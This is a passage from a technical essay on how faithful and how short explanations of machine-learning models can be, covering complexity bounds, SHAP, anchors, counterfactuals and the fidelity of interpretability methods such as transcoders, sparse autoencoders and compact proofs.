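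The paper's Proposition 7 shows that the excess can be as large as you like. Its example is an environment with one input and one right output, a long string with no short description. The entropy is zero because the output never varies, but any system that reliably prints the string needs an explanation long enough to specify it. The proposition doesn't show that there is a large excess in medicine, lending or conversation.

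The coding argument also gives an upper bound on the excess, which Suzuki and Wang don't mention. Let P be the true probabilities of the right outputs. If we use P in place of the system's own probabilities, we can describe Y with a program for P and a code that averages about H(Y|X) bits. Apart from small terms, the average C(Y|X) is therefore at most H(Y|X) + K(P), so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than K(P) bits. It can require a long explanation when the system must encode many fixed facts, but not merely because the right outputs are unpredictable. In the example where coin tosses fixed the answers in advance, K(P) is about a million bits, because P contains the whole list. In the repayment example, K(P) is tiny.

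Using the plain version of K, Suzuki and Wang show that K(P) is not also a floor on the length of a completely faithful explanation when a system performs almost perfectly. Their Proposition 8 applies the reasoning of the gap theorem to the environment: if a system has a completely faithful explanation much shorter than K(P), its probabilities differ from P, so it performs worse than the best possible system (assuming that every input sometimes occurs). Proposition 9 shows that the shortfall can be negligible. Suppose P is a simple distribution over strings, except that a tiny amount of probability has been moved from one string to another that has no short description. K(P) is large, because a program for P reveals which string gained probability. But a system that uses the original simple distribution performs almost perfectly and has a short explanation. If the complicated string has 1,000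 bits, moving a probability of about 2^(−1000) or less is enough.

The proof of Proposition 9 also needs a repair. Suzuki and Wang treat the length of the program that searches for the complicated string as a constant, but the program has to be given the amount of probability that moved. They can avoid this by having the program check more and more strings at increasing precision until it finds one that has clearly gained probability.

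Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of computing the average C(Y|X) for a real environment. They hypothesize instead that no short program is likely to generate text well, since computers did so poorly until large language models arrived. This is plausible for language, which is full of facts like those about balloons and birth dates, but the same claim about Go is false. A short program for exhaustive search finds a best move in every Go position if it has unlimited time, so C(Y|X) stays small however many positions the list contains. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on running time to future work.

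## Do explanations of single decisions escape the limit?

A letter explaining why a bank's network refused an applicant only has to cover how the network treats that person, or a few similar people, so it might be both short and exact even if K(f) is billions of bits. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also concerns individual decisions.

An explanation that covers only one applicant just repeats the decision, so a useful one has to cover a neighbourhood of similar applicants. Most popular methods do. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight of them approximate the model near a chosen input, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error.

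### What a smaller neighbourhood saves

Rao claims that local explanations are extremely short. According to his Theorem 3.15, if a model is L-Lipschitz, an explanation needs only on the order of log(Lr/δ) bits to stay within δ of the model everywhere in a ball of radius r.

His proof has two cases. In the first, r is at most δ/L, so the output anywhere in the ball is within δ of the output at its centre, and one constant is enough. This case is correct, but the ball is tiny. If L = 1, δ = 0.01 and incomes from 0 to 100,000 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ball reaches at most 1,000 either side of the applicant's income. The applicant then learns only that people almost identical to them get almost the same score.

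If r is larger, Rao divides the ball into on the order of (Lr/δ)^d smaller regions, where d is the number of inputs. His program finds which region an input is in and returns "the appropriate constant" for it. He counts the bits needed for r, δ and L, but not for the constants, which the program must also store. (He does count them in his Theorem 3.2, which uses the same kind of grid for the whole cube.) Neighbouring constants are close together, so a few bits per region are enough to record the change from one to the next. For a fixed d, the total is therefore on the order of (Lr/δ)^d bits.

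Some models need that many. The cone-shaped bumps used earlier for smooth functions also fit inside a neighbourhood. With ten inputs, L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the whole cube has room for 1.1 trillion bumps, and a smaller cube with sides of 0.2 has room for 3^10 = 59,049. By the same argument, some models need about 59,000 bits for this neighbourhood alone. Halving δ multiplies that number by 1,024 but adds only 1 to the logarithm in Rao's formula. Explaining this neighbourhood instead of the whole cube makes the explanation about 19 million times shorter, but its length still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

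For some models, explaining a single decision takes as much information as explaining the whole model. Suppose a model takes 1,000 yes-or-no facts about an application and computes a hidden parity, which is whether the number of yeses in a secret subset S is odd or even. Changing one fact reverses the output only if that fact is in S, so an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of changing each fact on its own reveals S. For nearly every S, such an explanation needs about 1,000 bits, as many as an explanation of the whole model, even though it covers only the original application and the 1,000 versions with one fact changed, out of 2^1000 possible inputs.

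Local methods usually return much less than a full approximation of the neighbourhood, for example one number for each fact about the applicant. That is far too little to describe a complex model, but the applicant doesn't want the whole model. The explanation's value depends on whether it lets anyone predict anything beyond the decision they already know.

### Which models an explanation rules out

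Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn that question into the test outlined in the first section, which measures how far an explanation narrows the set F of functions that the model might be. Their paper is the first version of the one cited earlier as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. For example, F might be all decision trees of depth 3 or less. Let F_predict be the functions in F that give the known output for the applicant, x₀, and let F_explain be the functions in F_predict for which the explanation would also be correct. The explanation is *informative* if F_explain has a strictly lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict.

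*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and toss a coin for each to give it a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set that matches the labels best:

R_n(F) = the average, over inputs and labels, of the highest value that (1/n) × Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) takes for any g in F.

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with a single function has a complexity of 0, because labels chosen by coin toss agree with it half the time on average. In a set with two functions, "always +1" and "always −1", one of them always matches the more common label, so the complexity is about 0.08 for n = 100.

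An explanation can rule out some functions without being informative. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero except where two leaves meet. Learning that the gradient at x₀ is zero rules out trees with a split exactly at x₀, but the remaining depth-3 trees can fit random labels as well as the full set of depth-3 trees can.

### Gradients

The gradient lists how fast the score starts to change as each fact changes. If the reader knows that the model is linear, the gradient and one output determine the whole model. If the reader knows only that it is differentiable, the gradient is uninformative, as Günther and colleagues prove:

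1. Take any sample of inputs with random labels, and a function in F_predict that fits them as well as possible.
2. The sample almost certainly doesn't include x₀ itself, so there is a neighbourhood of x₀ small enough to contain none of the sample.
3. Bend the function inside that neighbourhood until its gradient at x₀ matches the model's. Leave its value at x₀, and all its values outside the neighbourhood, as they were.
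4. The new function belongs to F_explain and fits the labels just as well. The two sets therefore have the same complexity.

The same thing happens with functions that are almost linear. For example, x + 0.001 × sin(1,000,000x) stays within 0.001 of a straight line of slope 1, but its slope ranges from −999 to 1,001. This function has a very short program, so a low K(f) doesn't guarantee that the gradient at a point reflects the overall trend.

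Limiting how steep the model can be isn't enough to fix this, because the slope could still change abruptly right next to x₀. Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative if curvature is also limited, so that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Predicting the output at distance h by following the gradient in a straight line then gives an error of at most βh²/2. For h = 0.1, that is 0.005 if β = 1, and 0.5 if β = 100. On a score from 0 to 1, the second bound is nearly worthless, but the gradient counts as informative in both cases because the definition requires only some reduction in complexity. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't measure how much information an explanation provides.

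The bank can also add a guarantee to the explanation without narrowing the set of possible models. If the bank certifies that the gradient changes no faster than a stated rate within a stated distance of the applicant, the gradient is informative for any differentiable model with limited slopes.

### Importance scores

SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, scores each fact by its contribution to the decision. It starts with the model's average output over the population, then fixes the applicant's facts one at a time, in every possible order, while drawing the other facts at random. A fact's score is the average change in output when SHAP fixes that fact.

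Take the eight-row loan table from the first section, with all inputs equally likely, approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The average output is 0.5. The network refuses an applicant with no recent default, heavy debts and a short time in the job, and the SHAP scores are:

| Fact | Score |
|---|---|
| No recent default | +0.125 |
| Heavy debts | −0.25 |
| Short time in job | −0.375 |

The scores add up to −0.5, the difference between this applicant's output and the average. The positive score suggests that the clean record helped, but the network would have refused this applicant with or without a default.

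Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative if the facts are continuous and the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share an exact value with the applicant. A sample of other people almost never includes someone with the same income to the last decimal place. A deep tree can therefore fit the sample with tiny leaves that avoid every input sharing a value with the applicant, then adjust its average output elsewhere.

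The result also holds for *additive* models, which add up a separate function of each fact, if those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. In such a model, SHAP gives the exact contribution of an income of 40,000, but an income of 41,000 might contribute a completely different amount. For trees of limited depth, SHAP is informative if the sample is large enough, because once all of a tree's leaves are needed to fit the sample, its average can't vary much.

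"Uninformative" sounds stronger than the test justifies. Anyone who knows the applicant's output and the SHAP scores can subtract the scores from the output to get the model's exact average output. In the example, 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, so the network approves half of all possible inputs. Rademacher complexity doesn't reflect this fact about the model, because a deep tree can fit any finite sample and still have any average output. Günther and colleagues go too far in concluding that such explanations give no tangible information unless the provider vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

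#### Two models with the same scores

Importance scores are a poor guide to what would happen if an applicant changed something. Suppose a model scores applicants only on income, incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000, and one applicant earns 30,000.

- Model A's score rises steadily from 0 at no income to 1 at 100,000.
- Model B's score falls steadily from 0.6 at no income to 0.2 at 40,000, then rises to about 0.93 at 100,000.

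Both models give the applicant a score of 0.3, and both have an average score of 0.5, so SHAP gives income a value of −0.2 in each. But earning another 10,000 would raise the applicant's score to 0.4 under model A and lower it to 0.2 under model B.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for every method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus its average over some baseline, and linear if, in an additive model, each fact gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the applicant.

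Suppose someone uses the scores from such a method to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the applicant, such as rising or falling with income. For each behaviour, take the lowest probability that the test gives the right answer on any model with that behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. They fix any behaviour near the applicant, then adjust the model far away until the average produces the score they want. The proof requires a class of models rich enough to include such functions, which neural networks of moderate size can compute.

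The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They tested how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near the applicant, sometimes did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

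Two of their supporting results need an extra condition. In one, they state that for models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models. This is true if the baseline inputs average zero. But their statement also covers the case where n = 2 and the only baseline point is 0.866, and there the sign is wrong for only about 1% of the models.

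The other, their Proposition 3.5, states that gradients succeed at a very local task where SHAP fails. The task is to distinguish models whose output changes by more than εδ within a distance δ of the applicant from models whose output changes by at most εδ/2. They claim that for any class of functions with a gradient at x₀, there is some δ for which the gradient distinguishes the two perfectly. This is false for the class of all differentiable functions, because for any δ, a function can be flat at x₀ and rise steeply at distance δ/2. If the curvature is at most β, the claim holds for δ = ε/(2β), because the slope at x₀ is then at most ¾ε for the less sensitive models and more than ¾ε for the others.

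It is often simpler to run the model again. Suppose the applicant asks whether earning up to 10,000 more could change the score by 0.01 or more, and L is 1 on the rescaled incomes. If the score changes that much at some income, it must also differ from the original score at every income less than 1,000 away. Six evenly spaced queries are therefore enough to detect the change. The number of queries needed rises quickly when several facts can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a similar test on ten pixels needs about 20,000 queries to detect more than 90% of sensitive models.

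### Guarantees for a whole region

An *anchor* is a rule, such as "income above 60,000", that covers the applicant and a region around them. It is given together with its *precision*, the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision as the applicant. If the precision is 100%, the anchor is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because the reader knows the decision throughout a region where people actually occur. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with any lower precision is uninformative for such trees, since the exceptions could be anywhere in the region.

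Here too, the test doesn't measure a rule's precision, which is useful to know. If the precision is 97%, a random person covered by the rule has a 97% chance of getting the same decision, whatever the model looks like, though that figure depends on who applies. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) likewise find that their measures of faithfulness, which they apply to anchors and other methods, depend on the inputs the model receives in use.

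Günther and colleagues also write that any number of uninformative explanations remain uninformative when combined. This is true of gradients for differentiable functions, but two anchors are enough to refute it in general. Suppose the network approves an applicant, and the bank provides two rules that cover this person:

- "Income above 60,000" has a precision of 95%.
- "Income above 60,000 and less than three years in the job" has a precision of 90%, and covers half of the people covered by the first rule.

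The first figure can be 95% only if the other half has a precision of 100%. Everyone with an income above 60,000 and at least three years in the job therefore gets approved, except perhaps in cases with zero probability. Each anchor alone fails the test for deep trees, but together they pass it.

*Counterfactual* explanations describe a change that would have reversed the decision. If the bank guarantees that it has found the smallest such change, the explanation is informative, because the applicant knows that every input closer to theirs gets the same decision they did. Practical algorithms usually find a nearby input with a different decision, without proving that it is the nearest. Günther and colleagues show that explanations without this guarantee are uninformative for continuous functions and deep trees, but informative for trees of limited depth. They are also informative for Lipschitz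 functions if the bank reveals the score at the new input. For example, if L = 1 and that score is 0.05 above the cut-off, every input less than 0.05 from the new one is also approved.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes what the missing guarantee means for a loan applicant. She is 32, with an income of $50,000 and a bank balance of $4,000. The bank refuses the loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies, and the counterfactual doesn't show whether the model approves 34-year-olds with that balance.

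They propose that the bank also state the range of values for which its advice holds. Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. On the card, the bank advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 marks, and adds that any larger amount also works as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It also warns that other changes, such as a new job, could alter the decision. They prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with such a region around either the applicant or the suggested change, and uninformative for complex models if it has neither. The theorem holds even if the region is tiny, so the card has to include the region's size.

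A similar card for SHAP addresses a different mistake, which is to assume that the prediction rises with age because the SHAP score for age does. In a heart-disease example from Günther and colleagues, the score for age rises with age among patients similar to the one being explained. But if only that patient's age increases, the model's prediction falls, because the scores of the other facts change too. They prove that this matters less if each score depends almost entirely on its own fact within the region. If the variance not explained by that fact is at most ε for each of d scores, an additive model matches the original there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. For ten facts and ε = 0.0001, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1.

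The applicant has to trust whoever certifies the region. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies outside auditors who can ask only for decisions and their local explanations, and proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries they need for basic consistency checks.

### Sufficient reasons

A *sufficient reason* is a set of the applicant's facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. It is like an anchor with 100% precision, but it must hold for every possible input, including those that never occur. Usually the set must also be minimal, so that removing any fact would break the guarantee.

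In the eight-row table, the refused applicant with no default, heavy debts and a short time in the job has exactly one minimal sufficient reason, "heavy debts and a short time in the job". The network refuses everyone with those two facts, with or without a default. An applicant can have more than one such reason. For someone with no default, light debts and a long time in the job, "no default and light debts" guarantees approval, and so does "no default and a long time in the job".

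Such a reason is completely true and can be very short even if K(f) is enormous. If an application has 40 yes-or-no facts, 40 bits are enough to mark which ones belong to the reason. This doesn't contradict the Complexity Gap Theorem, because the reason gives no prediction for inputs it doesn't cover. A reason containing two of the 40 facts covers a quarter of all possible inputs.

The number of facts a reason needs depends on the model. In a decision tree, the answers along the applicant's path fix the decision, so a minimal reason never needs more facts than the tree's depth. For parity, every reason must include all 40 facts.

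A function picked at random is nearly as bad. A reason that leaves out five facts covers 32 inputs, and the 31 besides the applicant's own must all have the same output as the applicant's. The chance of that is one in 2.1 billion. There are 658,008 ways to choose the five facts, so fewer than one applicant in 3,000 has a reason that leaves out five or more. For the rest, the shortest reason contains at least 36 of the 40 facts.

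A program can find a minimal reason by starting with all the applicant's facts and removing each in turn, putting it back if the decision is no longer fixed. This takes 40 checks and gives a reason from which nothing can be removed, though not necessarily the shortest one. For a decision tree, each check is easy, because it only has to find the leaves that are still reachable and see whether they agree. For a neural network, a check with 30 facts left free may involve about a billion inputs. Checking a network is NP-hard in general, because a network can compute any logical formula, and finding out whether its decision is fixed can be as hard as finding out whether any inputs make a formula true.

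Short reasons for single decisions can add up to a very long explanation. If the bank published a reason for every possible approval, a clerk could predict every decision by approving anyone who matches at least one reason and refusing everyone else. Together, the reasons would be a completely faithful global explanation, so they would need at least K(f) bits, apart from a small overhead. Each reason, written on its own as a rule over 40 facts, takes about 63 bits, because each fact must be "yes", must be "no" or doesn't matter. If K(f) is a billion bits, the bank would have to publish more than 15 million different reasons.

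## How closely do simplified versions of real networks match them?

Nobody knows K(f) for a large trained network, so nobody can calculate how often an explanation of a given length has to disagree with it. But researchers can build a simplified version of a network, run both on the same inputs and count the disagreements. This gives an upper limit on the smallest error possible for an explanation of that size. Some of the disagreements may be avoidable, because a better explanation of the same size may exist.

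### Distilling a network into a tree

*Distillation* trains one model, usually a smaller one, to copy the outputs of another. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used it to turn image classifiers into decision trees. At each branch of a *soft* tree, a weighted sum of all the pixels determines the probability of going right instead of left. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree outputs the probabilities from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

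On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a neural network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. A decision tree of depth 8 trained only on the correct labels reached at most 94.45%. A tree trained on a mixture of the labels and the network's predictions reached 96.76%.

Frosst and Hinton don't report how often the tree and the network agree, but their error rates limit how often they can. The distilled tree was wrong on 3.24% of images and the network on 0.79%, so they disagreed on at least 2.45% of images (the difference between the rates) and at most 4.03% (their sum). On a data set of capital letters described by numerical measurements, the tree was wrong on 19.0% of cases and the group of networks it copied on 4.1%, so they disagreed on between 14.9% and 23.1%.

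Distillation removed about 40% of the first MNIST tree's errors without changing the tree's form, so much of its shortfall came from how it was trained. Nobody knows how well the best tree of depth 8 would do. The tree also isn't very simple, since it has 255 questions with 785 adjustable numbers each, or about 200,000 in total, though a single decision uses only eight questions.

### Replacing parts of a language model

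Most language models are *transformers*, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and *MLP* layers process the information at each token separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the MLPs with components that are easier to interpret.

The substitute is a *cross-layer transcoder*. It reconstructs the outputs of the MLPs from a large set of *features*, units that often respond to something a person can recognise, such as two numbers ending in 6 and 9 that are about to be added. Each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and the use of few features at a time. For a small 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per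 token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features and an average of 235 active per token had an error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues then ran the 18-layer model with every MLP replaced and the attention layers unchanged. This replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To leave out easily predicted tokens, the team had picked prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the two models agree on ordinary text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports a match on about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of text, which makes the sample sound broader than it was.

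The measured match can depend greatly on the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match between a language model with 0.6 billion weights and its replacement model, but on a small set of prompts about one kind of task.

Errors also build up from layer to layer. Each part of the transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations altered by earlier errors. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late layers, and worse when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator. The new pictures kept the originals' composition and object placement but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

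The 50% figure is evidence about the method, not the complexity limit, because the replacement model isn't shorter than the original. If the 18-layer model is 2,000 numbers wide and its 17 MLPs have the usual shape, they contain about 540 million weights. Each of the replacement's 10 million features needs 2,000 weights to read from its layer and 2,000 more for each layer it writes to. Features write to nine layers on average, so together they need 200 billion weights. The replacement is simple only in the sense that few features are active at once, and there is no reason to think its K is below the model's. The match also depended on the method. It improved when Ameisen and colleagues used more features, and it was better than with a separate transcoder for each layer.

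### Error terms

Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* that gives exactly the same outputs as the original model on a single prompt. They run the original on that prompt, record its attention patterns and calculate the difference between each MLP's real output and the reconstruction. They then fix the attention patterns (and some scaling factors) at their recorded values and add the differences back as *error terms*.

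Matching the model exactly on a single prompt takes a lot of information. With 17 MLPs, a width of 2,000 and a prompt of 20 tokens, the error terms are 680,000 numbers, or about 11 million bits at 16 bits each, to predict one token. Each new prompt needs new error terms, which the method gets by running the original model. This is like adding a list of exceptions to an explanation, except that each correction is far longer than the answer it corrects. An explanation that stored the error terms for every prompt would need at least K(f) bits in total, and one that calculated them with the original model would have to contain that model. So the exact match on single prompts is no evidence that a simple, exact explanation of the model exists.

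The error terms make it possible to estimate how much is missing. Ameisen and colleagues draw an *attribution graph* for each prompt, with lines showing how much each feature, token and error term contributes to later features and to the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that they can trace to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. On one example, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for training transcoders, reports a score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with transcoders that leave 20% to 30% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained.

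Nobody reads the full graph, which can have millions of lines even for a short prompt. People read a pruned version, and pruning loses more of the computation. The *completeness score* measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that the graph still accounts for. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the scores were:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
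|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

These scores give a rough error-complexity curve for one prompt, with diminishing returns. Going from 27 to 55 nodes adds 0.12 to the score, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. The pruning method keeps the nodes with the highest estimated influence, so a different set of 27 might score higher.

A copy that gives the right output on one prompt may still work differently inside. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the activations of the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over the following layers.

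Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model selected 1945.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* simplifies the activations at one point in a network by rewriting them as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then feed this reconstruction to the rest of the model in place of the real activations. They usually measure the damage by the rise in *cross-entropy*, which is the average of the log perplexity from the section on capable networks. It is usually given in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

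Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the middle layers of several language models, with 64 features active per token. Some loss is unsurprising, because the reconstruction takes far fewer bits to specify than the original activations. GPT-2 has 768 activations per token at this point, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Identifying the 64 active features among the dictionary's 3,072 takes about 445 bits, and recording their strengths at 8 bits each takes another 512. But the rest of the model is unchanged, so the model with the autoencoder is no simpler than the model alone. The rise in cross-entropy from using the reconstruction measures only what is lost at one point.

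Other measures can make the loss look smaller. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the common measure "cross-entropy recovered":

(CE_zero − CE_recon) / (CE_zero − CE_clean)

CE_clean is the cross-entropy of the untouched model, CE_recon is the cross-entropy with the reconstruction, and CE_zero is the cross-entropy with all the activations at that point set to zero. If these are 3, 3.24 and 11 nats, the score is 97%, even though the rise of 0.24 nats lowers the probability that the model gives to the actual next token by about 21% (geometric mean over tokens). Setting the activations to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

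The share of variance explained can be even more misleading. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations. But a few of this model's activations are so large that a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance. The autoencoders reproduced this direction almost perfectly and left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the damage to the model fell by up to 44% with the same number of active features.

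*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found another avoidable source of error. The usual training method makes the reconstruction numerically close to the real activations, without accounting for its effect on the model's predictions. Karvonen added that effect to the training objective for the last 25 million tokens, 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run, and cut the rise in cross-entropy by 20% to 50%. Several other corrections gave similar gains, but combining them added little, so they probably fix the same error. A closer match didn't reliably make the features more useful, since scores improved on some interpretability tests and fell on others.

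A good part of the measured loss therefore came from how people trained autoencoders. The rest might come from the limit of 64 features or from undiscovered faults in training, and these experiments can't separate the two.

Two autoencoders can also match a model equally well but use different features. Delisle and Tan trained several on GPT-2 from different random starting points. Of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions in one autoencoder, an average of 47 had no counterpart in another. In another experiment, a penalty on large feature strengths raised the share of features with a counterpart from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

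### Training networks to have smaller circuits

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or part of the network, that could still do it when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right completion. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary,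 *dense* model that predicted the training data equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the complete model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

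Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both for training and for use. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. For a model of a given size, fewer nonzero weights meant smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions, so this trade-off isn't fixed.

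Small circuits for 20 tasks don't provide a short description of the whole model. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits for its position and 16 for its value. A model with 10 million nonzero weights would therefore take about 270 million bits, as much as the text of 70 books of 100,000 words each. A shorter exact description may exist, but the circuits don't provide one.

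The sparse model is also a different function from the dense model, so explaining one doesn't explain the other. To connect them, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges* that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single-quote character. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they describe the results as preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a large share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models.

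Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Their experiments don't test this because they chose simple tasks.

### Proving how accurate a model is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the trade-off between a proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. For each network, they looked for proofs that the network is right on at least a certain share of the 16.8 million possible inputs. A proof consists of a general argument and a calculation on the network's weights, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

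The networks all work in much the same way. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, so the largest number gets most of it, and the network copies the number it attends to. Three kinds of proof use more and more of this knowledge:

1. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and uses no knowledge of how it works.
2. The *cubic* proof examines the parts of the network separately. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix those numbers. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four.
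3. *Sub-cubic* proofs check combinations of two. Because attention depends mainly on size, they can treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume the worst case within it.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% |

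Since the right answer is always the largest number, a network's accuracy is also the fidelity of the explanation "it returns the largest number". This explanation agrees with an average network on 99.92% of inputs. The sub-cubic proof guarantees agreement on only 70.2%, but the actual agreement is the same whichever proof one uses. Even at 99.92%, the explanation is wrong on about 13,000 inputs. Listing them with the network's answers would take about 400,000 bits, more than the 266,000 bits of the network's 8,320 weights at 32 bits each.

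The last row of the table shows how much a guarantee can depend on technique. A proof that takes the worst case for each part of a network separately may combine circumstances that can't occur together. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer's score when the last number is even and 0 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but the two separate minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one part to the other before finding the worst case. This raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations. They tried 102 proof strategies, but a better one may exist.

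Better knowledge of a network also improves a proof's guarantee without making the proof longer. Some of the sub-cubic proofs approximate the table that determines attention as a single pattern, in which only the size of a number matters. These proofs tended to give higher guarantees for networks where the approximation was more accurate.

Small irregularities are harder to deal with. In the attention table, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so the main pattern alone approximates the table very well. But the table is a product of several matrices. If a proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine as badly as possible, its limit on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build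 up. If this conjecture is right, some short proofs are impossible, not just undiscovered. They suggest that reasoning about typical errors instead of the worst case might avoid the problem.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of how a network works on both accuracy and simplicity. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later studies proved useful guarantees for networks that had learned modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) and related operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. People wrote the earlier proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* explores whether a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, could supply the explanation for a proof.

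## Where do the disagreements fall?

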